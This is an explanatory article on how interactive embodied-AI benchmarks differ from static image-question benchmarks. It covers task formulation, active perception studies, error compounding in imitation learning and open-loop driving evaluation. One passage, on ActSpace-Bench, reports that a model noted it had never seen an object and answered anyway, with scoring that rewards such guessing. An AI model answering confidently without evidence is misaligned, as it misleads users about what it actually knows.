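# Embodied AI benchmarks and image-question benchmarks: what testing a model in action shows that question answering does not

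## Three ways to test a model that sees: questions, simulators and robots

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Chat assistants that can describe a photograph are VLMs, and engineers now also use VLMs to steer robots. Researchers test these models with two kinds of benchmark. An image-question benchmark, also called a static benchmark, is a fixed set of images or videos with questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. In an interactive benchmark, the model controls a body, usually a simulated one. Its actions change what it sees next, and its score depends on the state of the world when it finishes. Embodied AI is the study of systems that act through a body. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) contrasted it with "internet AI", meaning pattern recognition on images, videos and text gathered from the web.

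The household request "put the clean mug in the cupboard" shows how the tests differ. The kitchen has a clean mug on the counter, a dirty mug in the sink and a closed cupboard.

### Questions about a photograph

To turn the request into an image-question test, someone photographs the kitchen and writes questions about the picture, such as "Where is the clean mug?", "Is the cupboard door open?" and "What has to happen before the mug can go in?" The model receives the photograph with one question and answers in a word or a sentence, without having to move the mug. A program then compares the answer with a reference answer.

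Even this simple arrangement needs a rule for what counts as correct, since people describe the same thing differently. For *VQA*, an early large dataset of this type, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's answer as min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. If two of the ten people wrote "left" for the position of the clean mug, a model that answers "left" gets two thirds of a point. If three or more wrote it, the model gets the full point. The researchers decided against softer measures of word similarity because they often group together words such as "left" and "right". Exact matching was practical because 89% of the answers were single words.

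### A rollout in a simulator

In a simulator, the same request starts a rollout, or episode, which is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting state to success, failure or the step limit. The policy is whatever maps the observations and the instruction to the next action, whether a general-purpose VLM or a program built for robots. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of simulated chores, has an instruction similar to the mug request, "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker".

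An ALFRED policy sees only the view from the robot's camera. At each step it picks one of 13 actions. Five move the robot or turn its gaze, seven act on objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice), and the last ends the rollout. To act on an object, the policy must also mark the object's pixels in the current image. For the mug in the kitchen, a successful run would go roughly like this: find the cupboard, open it, walk to the counter, pick up the clean mug, carry it back, put it inside, and stop.

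The simulator records the exact state of every object, so a program can score each rollout. In ALFRED, a rollout succeeds if the objects' final positions and states match the goal, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Shridhar and colleagues added two finer measures. One gives partial credit. For "put a hot potato slice on the counter", a policy that slices the potato but leaves a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four goal conditions and gets 50%. The other multiplies the score by L\*/max(L\*, L), where L is the number of actions the policy took and L\* is the number in a demonstration, so a policy that takes twice as many actions as the demonstration gets half the credit.

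Rollouts also end after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall. Five people working under the same restrictions completed 91% of 100 sampled tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks are feasible. The 2019 baseline, a neural network, completed less than 5%, but that result is now outdated.

### A trial on a physical robot

On a physical robot, the images come from real cameras and the policy's output has to become motor commands. There is no database of object positions, so a person or extra sensors have to check whether the mug is in the cupboard. Somebody then has to put everything back for the next trial.

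Many robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA) to control their movements. A VLA usually starts as a VLM, which developers then train to output robot movements from images and an instruction. *Ludi0.1* (Chung, Cong and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of model on a humanoid robot. Its VLM receives camera images, a transcript of the user's speech and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses one tool: speak, look up named places, walk to a place, check whether an object is within reach, run the VLA, or wait. Given the mug request, such a system would walk to the counter, check whether the mug is within reach, and run the VLA to grasp it. The VLA sends 30 commands to the arm and gripper, about one second of movement, before it uses a new image. The developers trained the VLA to pick up and place objects, so it could not open a cupboard door without training for that skill.

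The division of labour in that robot corresponds to two levels of action. High-level actions are commands such as "find an apple" or "walk to the counter", each of which stands for a series of movements. Low-level actions are the movements themselves. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks for general-purpose VLMs, describes a typical low-level action for a robot arm as seven numbers: three for the displacement of the gripper, three for its rotation, and one for open or closed. The boundary between the levels is not sharp. ALFRED's "move ahead" is a single movement, but its "pick up" stands for all the finger movements needed to grasp an object, and the literature classifies the benchmark as both high-level and low-level. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which actions the policy had to choose and which were provided ready-made.

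A policy works in closed loop when it chooses each action after seeing the effect of the last one. In open loop it doesn't get this feedback, either because a program scores its outputs against recorded data or because the robot carries out a sequence of actions without new observations. Practical systems mix the two. The humanoid's VLA closes the loop about once a second, so if the mug slips mid-movement, the model can't correct for it until the next image.

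In a simulated copy of their robot, Chung and colleagues found policies that scored well in open loop but failed the task in closed loop. A similar problem arises when a model only gives advice and a person acts on it. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests VLMs as assistants to simulated people doing physical tasks such as cooking. The simulated cook has to react to the advice, because a recording cannot show what the cook would have done after different advice. With help from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, the simulated people completed 53.5% of the tasks within the time limit.

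### The interactive task as a decision process

Researchers usually write the interactive task as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state of the world and the action taken, and "partially observable" means that the policy never sees that state in full. In the formulation of Yang and colleagues, applied here to the mug, the parts are these:

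- The hidden state s covers everything true of the kitchen at a given moment: where both mugs are, how far the cupboard door is open, what already stands on the shelf behind it.
- The observation o is what the camera delivers, which depends on the state and on where the robot stands.
- The action a is whatever the interface allows, high-level or low-level. (The interface is everything between model and robot, including the observations, permitted actions, feedback, memory, tools and prompts.)
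- The transition T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ once the policy takes action a in state s. The mug may end up in the gripper, or on the floor.
- The goal test g(s) is 1 if the state satisfies the instruction and 0 if it does not.

The policy is a rule π(aₜ | L, hₜ), which gives the probability of each action at step t from the instruction L and the history hₜ of images and actions up to that point. It needs the history because one image is rarely enough to determine the state. For example, once the robot has turned towards the cupboard, the counter is out of view, and the policy can locate the mug only from earlier images. A good policy maximises the probability that g equals 1 at the end. A benchmark estimates that probability with the success rate, which is the average final value of g over N rollouts.

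*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, builds its goal tests from formal statements such as Open(X), On(A, B) and In(A, B). The goal for the kitchen would be In(mug, cupboard), where "mug" means the clean one. One group of LIBERO tasks also requires the robot to choose between similar objects, by moving the right one of two bowls that differ only in location.

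Benchmarks also differ in when they apply the test. LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as all the statements are true, whereas ALFRED examines the state after the policy has finished. If a robot puts the mug in the cupboard but would knock it out again while withdrawing its arm, the rollout succeeds under LIBERO's rule, because it ends before the mug falls, and fails under ALFRED's.

An image question is the smallest case of the same scheme. The policy gets one observation, which somebody else chose, and takes one action, the answer, which ends the process. The transition T plays no part because the answer changes nothing in the kitchen, and the scoring program compares the answer with a reference without examining a resulting state. A benchmark of 1,000 image questions is therefore 1,000 separate one-step rollouts, and a wrong answer to one does not affect the next. Video questions are the same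 in this respect, because the frames do not depend on what the model does.

Embodied question answering falls between this smallest case and the full one. In *Embodied Question Answering*, Das, Datta and colleagues (2017) placed a simulated agent at a random spot in a house and gave it a question such as "What color is the car?". The agent has to find the car before it can answer. Das and colleagues saw control as the crucial difference from image questions, because a model that answers questions about a photograph is limited to the view it is given, while their agent could move to a better one. Its movements change what it observes but not the house itself, and the score still depends on an answer.

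The format is still in use, and it remains difficult. *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) reports results on 150 such tasks and counts a missing answer or a failure to stop as wrong. One existing method, which gave the model GPT-6.1 Sol a memory of the three-dimensional scene, answered about a third correctly.

### Six test beds

Much of the evidence on interactive testing comes from a handful of simulated environments.

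- ALFRED (2019) has 25,743 written instructions for household chores in 120 simulated rooms. *AgentSpec* (2026) still used seven of its tasks, among them cleaning a mug and placing it on the coffee machine, though with a limit of 200 steps and a list of nearby visible objects to help the policy.
- ALFWorld is the text version of ALFRED. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, replaced the images with sentences that list the objects in view, and the small movements with typed commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2".
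- Habitat (2019) is a fast simulator of photorealistic building interiors, used above all for navigation. It can render more than 10,000 images a second on one graphics processor.
- CALVIN tests a robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch and coloured blocks. Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021), in *CALVIN*, defined 34 tasks for it, with commands going to the arm 30 times a second; the official test, as *Chain of World* (2026) describes it, consists of 1,000 rollouts of five instructions each.
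- LIBERO (2023) offers 130 tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each for training.
- SIMPLER reproduces two widely used physical robot set-ups in simulation. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built it to test policies that had learned from real robot data.

### From 2015 to 2026

This line of work began with the 2015 VQA dataset, which had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Embodied question answering was posted in late 2017 and presented at a computer vision conference in 2018, and Habitat and ALFRED followed a year later. Savva and colleagues expected at the time that simulators would take over the role that datasets had played in computer vision. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) counts 160 embodied benchmarks released between 2017 and 2026, from 2 in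 the first year to a peak of 36 in 2024. The count is broad and includes benchmarks for self-driving cars and multi-player games. Only 113 of the 160 are closed-loop, meaning that they run a policy in an environment and score the outcome. Another 43 score predictions or generated video in open loop, and the last 4 turn a model's predictions into actions and score those. The shift that Savva and colleagues expected has not been steady, since new open-loop benchmarks outnumbered new closed-loop ones by 13 to 6 in 2025.

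### Why image questions dominate

Developers of general-purpose models have good reasons to rely on image questions, most obviously cost. A set of questions needs pictures, text and reference answers. According to *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an interactive benchmark also needs scenes, objects with physical properties, task templates, success conditions and scripts to run it all, and someone has to maintain these as the simulator changes. Nobody can reliably estimate the difference in cost, because most benchmark papers do not report comparable budgets. Physical trials add other problems. Savva and colleagues noted in 2019 that robots run no faster than real time, can damage themselves or their surroundings, and work under conditions that another laboratory will struggle to recreate. Li and colleagues say that lighting, camera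 positions and workspaces are hard to standardise even when the objects are the same.

Image questions are also the same for every model. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a paper that argues for tests with interaction, grants that a fixed input and a single reference answer allow comparison under standard conditions. Any VLM can take such a test as it is, but to control a robot it needs an interface that somebody has to design. However, the questions in a fixed set can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then overstate what they can do.

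Larger samples also make results more precise. If a model succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate over N trials is √(0.25/N), assuming the trials are independent. The standard error is 11 percentage points for 20 trials on a physical robot and half a point for 10,000 questions. A five-point gap between two models is therefore solid evidence of a difference with 10,000 questions, but almost none with 20 robot trials.

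Finally, a wrong answer is easier to interpret than a failed rollout. Liu and colleagues observe that manipulation tasks draw on several kinds of knowledge at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to determine. A model that points to the dirty mug when asked for the clean one has misread the picture or the question. If a rollout ends without the clean mug in the cupboard, the robot may have picked the wrong mug, lost track of the cupboard or let the handle slip, and the success rate alone doesn't show which.

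## Choosing what to look at

A rollout can fail because the robot never saw what it needed. Suppose the robot in the mug example starts in the doorway, facing the fridge. Before it can do anything with the clean mug, it has to decide where to go, where to point its camera, and when it has seen enough to act. Researchers call this active perception. An image question removes this problem because its author has already chosen an informative view, so a model that answers correctly might not have found that view by itself.

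### OpenEQA: a recorded tour and a live search

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) updated embodied question answering for general-purpose models. It contains 1,636 questions about more than 180 real places, mainly homes and offices. Annotators watched a video tour of each place and wrote the kind of question a user might ask smart glasses or a household robot. Two other people checked each question. The questions fall into seven categories, including recognising objects, finding them, and working out spatial relations such as which way to turn for the kitchen.

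OpenEQA has two settings. In the episodic-memory setting, the model answers from images of the recorded tour, as smart glasses might answer from a record of the wearer's day. The active setting reuses 557 of the questions, all about scanned homes that a simulator can render. The robot starts where the tour started and has to explore before it answers. It can move around but can't open doors or cupboards.

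The answers are free text, so a language model compares each one with a human answer and gives it a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The overall score is

C = (100% / N) × Σ (σᵢ − 1)/4,

so an answer with a mark of 3 earns half credit. On a sample of 300 questions, the language model's marks had a correlation of 0.91 with human marks, about as high as the correlation between two people. The active setting also has an efficiency score, which reduces the credit for extra steps by the same formula as ALFRED's, with a reference path in place of the demonstration.

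People who watched the tours scored 86.8%. The best model at the time, GPT-4V, scored 49.6% on a sample of 500 questions, and the language model GPT-4 scored 33.5% without any images. Images helped overall, but on spatial questions, models that had them often did no better than GPT-4 without them. Meta's announcement of the benchmark, *OpenEQA* (2024), gives the example of someone who is watching TV on the living-room couch and asks which room is directly behind them. Models with images from the tour guessed almost at random.

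In OpenEQA's active setting, GPT-4V scored 41.8%, compared with 46.6% when it answered questions about the same group of homes from recorded tours. A fixed program controlled the search in the active setting. It steered the robot towards the edges of the explored area, whatever the question was, and GPT-4V then answered from the resulting images. Majumdar and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the length of the robot's recordings, which contained many irrelevant images. The 4.8-point drop is also small given standard errors of about three points for each score. The active setting can test active perception, but these 2024 results do not show how well any model chooses where to look.

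### The cost of finding the views

*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose what to look at. Its 328 tasks, set in 125 simulated scenes, include finding places, moving objects, handing things to people and answering questions. The model has up to 24 steps, and at each one it picks a movement, an interaction or an answer from a list. The best of the 19 models tested, GPT-4o, completed 25.0% of the tasks. People who had never seen the tasks completed 97.3% with the same views and options. These models are now old, but their errors are still instructive. Some models stayed in one part of the scene, and others answered before they had seen the rest. *EmbodiedEval* did not also test the models with the right views already supplied, so we can't tell how many failures came from poor searching and how many from misreading what was in view.

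Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Seeking in Space*. Their benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, has 994 questions about 72 real indoor scenes. Each scene is a network of photographs taken at known positions, and the model moves between them by stepping about 0.3 metres in one of four directions or turning about 45 degrees left or right. The starting photograph never shows all the objects in a question. The model has 40 moves, and after each one it receives the new photograph and its position relative to the start. Only the starting photograph and the eight most recent ones remain available, but the model keeps a written log of its moves.

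The questions ask about distances and directions, for example how far the cabinet is from the shelf, or where the fireplace lies relative to the starting position. To separate searching from reasoning, Liu and colleagues kept the model that answers the same and changed who chose the views. If S(π) is the model's expected score when policy π collects the images, the cost of having to find them is

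Δ = S(π_ideal) − S(π_model).

Here π_ideal follows the shortest route that shows all the necessary objects, and π_model is the model's own exploration. A 40-step random walk serves as a lower baseline. The scores below are percentages for eight of the 23 models, with partial credit for distance estimates that are nearly right.

| Model | No images | Random walk | Ideal route | Own exploration | Loss (ideal minus own) |
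|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1 | 61.8 | 89.7 | 68.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6 | 59.2 | 80.9 | 61.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2 | 61.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.0 | 55.6 | 75.3 | 45.2 | 30.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9 | 54.0 | 67.5 | 40.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1 | 56.9 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 42.2 |
| VST-7B-RL (spatially trained) | 36.1 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 31.0 | 3.2 |

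All six commercial models scored 12 to 32 points lower when they had to find the views themselves than when they were given views from an ideal route. GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra beat Claude Opus on the ideal route, but Opus came first when the models explored, and Terra dropped to fourth. Human experts scored 82.5% on a sample of the questions, but they answered from ideal views, so the study has no human score for exploration.

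Seven of the 23 models had extra training on spatial or embodied reasoning, but it gave them no advantage here. Even on the ideal route, none of them scored more than one point above its own result without images. VST-7B-RL's small loss does not show that it explored well, because better views did not help it. Size may be part of the reason, since the specialised models have at most eight billion parameters, and two general-purpose models of similar size, InternVL3.5-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gained nothing from the ideal route.

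Some of the loss also comes from forgetting, because a model given the ideal route sees every image at once, while a model that explores loses access to its older images. Terra scored 78% on questions whose evidence was still available. It scored 26% when it had seen the evidence but could no longer view it, mostly because it declined to answer. Opus fell only from 87% to 83%.

To allow for this, Liu and colleagues repeated the random walk with the same limit on images. Sol's own exploration then beat the random walk by 25.6 points, Terra's by 17.3, Sonnet's by 14.4 and Opus's by 12.3. Haiku was only 2 points ahead and Luna was 6 behind. The four strongest models therefore choose views with a purpose. Most of their advantage would have been hidden in a comparison that ignored memory.

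### Deciding when to stop

The model also has to decide when to stop exploring. The Claude models typically answered after 11 to 17 of their 40 moves, which is often too early. A random walk passes all the evidence within 20 steps in 36.7% of episodes and within 40 steps in 56.2%, so there was usually more to find. The GPT models tended to use all their moves, but about a third of Sol's and Terra's moves led back to photographs they had already seen.

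More moves do not guarantee a better search. In one episode, Haiku turned on the spot near the start and answered after 12 moves without facing the cabinet in the question. Sonnet turned left in the same room, saw the cabinet after one move, and answered correctly after six.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer when evidence is missing. For 63 questions in the main results, they removed every photograph of one of the objects, so the correct response was to decline. Terra declined 84% of these questions and Opus declined none. In 37% of its episodes, Opus noted that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. The scoring rewards guessing, because declining an answerable question earns nothing. Terra attempted only 61% of the answerable questions but scored 87% on those, compared with 79% for Opus, which attempted them all. Part of Opus's lead therefore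 comes from guessing, and a rule that penalised wrong answers would narrow the gap.

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with stopping in *ESI-Bench*. Its 3,081 simulated tasks require the model to move around and sometimes to handle objects, for example to find out what a container can hold. They compared four conditions: the starting view alone, 30 views from a random path, the model's own exploration, and the views along a reference path. The models settled on an answer early and with high confidence, however weak the evidence, whereas people looked for views that might prove them wrong.

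In most task types, the models did well with the reference views, so Hong and colleagues blame most failures on poor choices of action. One bad move gives an uninformative view, which leads to another bad move. The models also did clearly better with their own exploration than with random views. In ActSpace-Bench, by contrast, all six commercial models scored higher with 40 random photographs than with their own exploration. The results probably differ because ActSpace-Bench drew its random photographs from the whole scene and let the model see them all at once, while many ESI-Bench questions need one particular view or action that a random path is unlikely to include.

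### Searching over longer distances

The model in *Seeking in Space* explores to answer questions, whereas *Lost on Campus* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests navigation and question answering separately in the same places. The researchers reconstructed 15 outdoor areas of a university campus from video, in enough detail for a virtual camera to move freely. In each of 1,500 navigation cases, the model sees a picture taken 5 to 25 metres away and has to stop within 5 metres of where it was taken. They also created 6,000 spatial questions, mostly multiple-choice, to test skills that navigation needs, such as predicting the view after a series of moves or locating the robot on a map.

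Gemini-3-Flash did best of the eight models on both tests, with 63.1% on the questions and 49.6% on navigation. It came within 5 metres of the target in 67.7% of navigation cases, but did not stop there in more than a quarter of those. InternVL3.5-8B reached the target area in 48.6% of cases and stopped there in only 13.7%. The models often failed to recognise that they had arrived, which a question about a single well-chosen image does not test.

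*SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combines exploration with practical tasks. Its 760 tasks, set in eight simulated environments, include household chores, city travel and three-dimensional puzzles. The model sees one camera image at a time and gives high-level commands. GPT-5 did best of the 15 models tested, with an overall success rate of 17.4%. In the physical environments, the models averaged 50.2% on tasks that only required handling objects and 4.2% on tasks that also required navigation. This suggests that finding things is a major difficulty, but the combined tasks also involve more steps, and the benchmark has no condition in which the model is given the right views.

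### Poor judgement or poor steering?

These low scores might come from models that know where to look but handle the movement commands badly or run out of steps on the way. To test this, a study has to keep one part of the problem fixed. The published results of OpenEQA, EmbodiedEval and SpatialWorld include no such test. *Seeking in Space* and ESI-Bench separate obtaining the views from interpreting them, but their main scores do not distinguish a model that chooses the wrong destination from one that gets lost on the way to the right one. *Lost on Campus* goes further, with experiments on the choice of moves.

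Short step limits explain little of the models' poor results. Expert demonstrations in EmbodiedEval took 10.7 steps on average, against a limit of 24. SpatialWorld allows twice the number of actions a person needed, plus ten. In ActSpace-Bench, the ideal route fits within 40 moves in 227 of the 234 episodes, and the main results leave out the other seven. The Claude models also stopped with more than half their moves unused. *Theory of Space* (2026) also found inefficient exploration in multi-room scenes. Simple rule-based explorers covered the target area in about 9 steps, while the models needed at least 14, and the extra steps did not give them a more accurate picture of the layout.

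The movement commands are harder to rule out as a cause of poor results. The human success rate in EmbodiedEval shows that people can use its controls, but models may still struggle with them. In ActSpace-Bench, a model uses up a step when it tries to move where there is no photograph, whereas the random walk only makes moves that succeed, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the model. Every commercial model except Luna still saw all the evidence significantly more often than a random walk of the same length, so poor steering did not outweigh the benefit of their choices. Twelve of the 17 other models did significantly worse than the random walk, often because they turned on the spot or went back and forth between a few views. They may have chosen badly where to look or struggled with the commands.

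*Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. It tested eight models in a simulated home and showed each one the exact view it had to reach, so the model did not have to decide what to look for. The model could step 0.25 metres in four directions, turn by 45 degrees, tilt the camera and stop. It succeeded only if its final position and camera angle matched the target exactly. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, succeeded in 12.0% of tasks, while people succeeded in 93% of a sample of 100.

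Li and colleagues then tested turning and walking separately with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that had scored only 2.8% on the full task. It succeeded in 80.5% of tasks when the start and target differed only in camera direction, but in only 10.0% when they differed only in position. The model could often match two views, but it could rarely work out which steps would take it from one to the other. Some of the gap may arise because there are only eight directions to face and usually many more places to stand. Still, a model with this weakness would do badly on any exploration test, even if it chose its destinations well.

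The outdoor experiments again suggest a problem with judgement. Zheng and colleagues first checked that the task was possible with the available moves. A program that knew the true positions and followed the shortest path succeeded in all 150 sampled cases. On the same cases, they asked Qwen3.5-27B to propose several series of moves at each decision and rendered the view that each would lead to. The success rate rose by 38.7 percentage points when a program chose the proposal that ended closest to the target, but by only 4.7 when the model compared the resulting views and chose for itself. The model had often proposed a good series of moves and then failed to select it. The program had the advantage of knowing the true distances, but it used only moves that the model had proposed.

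Steering also improves with training, which suggests that the controls are adequate. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on routes from a rule-based expert, then tested it in homes it had not seen. With the same moves and step limits, its success rate on the full task rose from 2.8% to 50.8%.

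## Errors that build up, and recovery from them

A robot that has found the clean mug still has to reach it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. A mistake at one step affects later steps, unlike a wrong answer in a question set. If the robot drops the mug, the policy has to deal with that before it can go on. Success on a long task therefore depends on both how often the policy makes mistakes and how well it recovers from them, and accuracy on single questions does not measure recovery.

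### What one percentage point is worth

If each step were a separate question, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would score one point below an agent that gets 99% right. In a task of T steps where every step has to succeed, an agent with an error chance of ε at each step has a (1 − ε)ᵀ chance of completing the task. Over 50 steps, that is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, for the weaker agent and 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, for the stronger one.

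An agent can make up for lower accuracy per step by recovering from its errors. If the 98% agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of success is (1 − ε(1 − r))ᵀ. If it repairs half of them, unrepaired errors occur at only 1% of steps, and its chance of success rises to 61%, the same as the more accurate agent's.

| Agent | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% reliable, no repairs | 82% | 36% | 13% |
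| 99% reliable, no repairs | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% reliable, repairs half its errors | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% reliable, repairs nine in ten | 98% | 90% | 82% |

A question set would rank all three 98% agents below the 99% agent because it doesn't measure repairs. It also takes fewer rollouts than questions to distinguish the two agents that make no repairs. The 24-point gap with 100 rollouts per agent is 3.5 times its standard error, compared with 1.8 times for the one-point gap with 1,000 questions per agent.

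These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that any unrepaired error ruins the task, and that repairs take no extra steps and cause no new errors. None of these assumptions holds in real tasks. Errors often cluster, and an agent that gets every step wrong in 2% of tasks and never errs in the rest is also 98% reliable per step, but it completes 98% of its tasks. The formula also underestimates success when some errors are harmless, and overestimates it when repairs use up the step limit.

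### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The calculation assumes a fixed error rate, but many robot policies make errors more often after the first one. Developers usually train a VLA to imitate the recorded actions of an expert, often a person steering the robot. The recordings contain only states the expert reached. If the policy moves the gripper five centimetres to the left of the mug, the camera image may be unlike any in the training data, and the policy may then make another error that moves the gripper further away.

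Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let J(π\*) be the same for the expert. If the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε.

The bound contains T² because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, up to T of them. With ε at 0.02, the extra cost is at most 2 for a 10-step task and at most 50 for a 50-step task. Since 50 steps can never cost more than 50, this level of accuracy in the expert's states guarantees nothing better than the worst case at that length.

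This is a worst case, and errors do less harm in many tasks, but some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. With an error rate of 2%, the program makes an average of one mistake in 50 items if it always receives the correct previous item. If it uses its own previous output instead, the formula for this example gives between 14 and 15 mistakes.

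The same paper, presented in 2011, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. In the mug task, the expert would show how to get back to the mug from five centimetres to the left.

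After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1).

ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve on the states visited during training, and the O(1) term does not grow with the length of the task. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². With u at 3 and ε_N at 0.02, the main term for 50 steps is 3, compared with 50 under the earlier bound. But if the wrong action smashes the mug, the expert can't repair the damage. In such tasks u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again.

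The improvement requires the policy to learn the right action in a wider range of states, so ε_N may be higher than ε. It also requires an expert to label what the policy did.

### Recorded drives and actual driving

The clearest older test of whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance comes from self-driving research. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models in the CARLA driving simulator. Each model learned to copy the steering of an automated expert, which continued to control the throttle and brake. The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the model's steering and the expert's on recorded drives, and the closed-loop score was how many of 25 trips the model completed when it drove.

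In a town and weather that the models had not trained on, the correlation between the two scores had a strength of only 0.39 out of 1 for the half of the results with the lowest steering error. Two models had similar error, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large error in a turn is enough to cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over a long recording.

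The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from two side cameras facing 30 degrees left and right. The side images resemble what a car would see after veering off course, so they test the model in some of the states its own mistakes might lead to. The higher correlations fit the theory well, but models trained with disturbances or side cameras did not consistently drive better.

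Changing the error measure also helped. When Codevilla and colleagues reduced each steering command to left, straight or right and counted disagreements, the correlation was 0.65 even with ordinary recordings. Adding up errors over successive steps was no better than using the plain absolute error.

Later work found a weaker relationship on harder roads. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 model variants on 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They scored driving by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score, and the best existing measure reached 0.61. Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They estimated uncertainty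 by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its predictions varied.

Open-loop tests on real recordings can also give good scores to a planner that receives no information about its surroundings. Researchers often score planners on the recorded drives in the nuScenes dataset by measuring the distance between the predicted path and the path the human driver took. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a simple planner that received the car's past path and speed but no camera images or laser scans. It performed about as well as planners that used these sensors, and its average distance error was about 20% lower. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that planners with cameras also relied mainly on the car's own speed, acceleration and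 direction when they had access to them. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a car that continues its present motion will usually stay close to the human's path, but on a real road a planner without cameras or laser scans could not brake for a pedestrian.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are valuable because they are fast, and that the real problem is the choice of test data and measures. The gains from the side cameras support this view. But a fixed recording can include only some of the situations that a policy's mistakes might produce, and different policies make different mistakes.

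### Four general-purpose models on RoboColiseum

The bounds above apply to policies trained on demonstrations. General-purpose models can control a robot without such training, but they also have to deal with the effects of their own errors. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested four general-purpose models through a control program called Agent2Act. The paper is RoboColiseum's report on its own simulation platform for testing robot policies.

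At each turn, the model receives camera images, the robot's measured position and a short history of its own decisions. It can also request depth readings, which give the distance to objects and include simulated noise. The model then proposes a movement and predicts the result. Agent2Act checks that the robot can make the movement, carries it out for a limited time, and reports any difference between the requested and actual motion.

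The platform has four main tracks. Instruction following mostly involves picking up the object that an instruction describes, and spatial reasoning includes ordering or stacking blocks. General manipulation includes clearing a desk, pouring, and carrying a pot with both hands. The robustness track repeats the instruction-following tasks with changes such as different lighting or camera positions. The scores below are percentages that include partial credit for completed stages, so they are not success rates. Paimon, a specialised robot policy, led the platform's overall ranking.

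| Model | Overall | Instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (specialised) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

Argon ran with a lower reasoning setting than the other models because its responses were too slow. Each model attempted each case once, so the 0.3-point gap between Opus and Astra is no reason to prefer one over the other. The weakness in manipulation is much clearer, since all four models scored at least 16 points below every specialised policy in the report's ranking.

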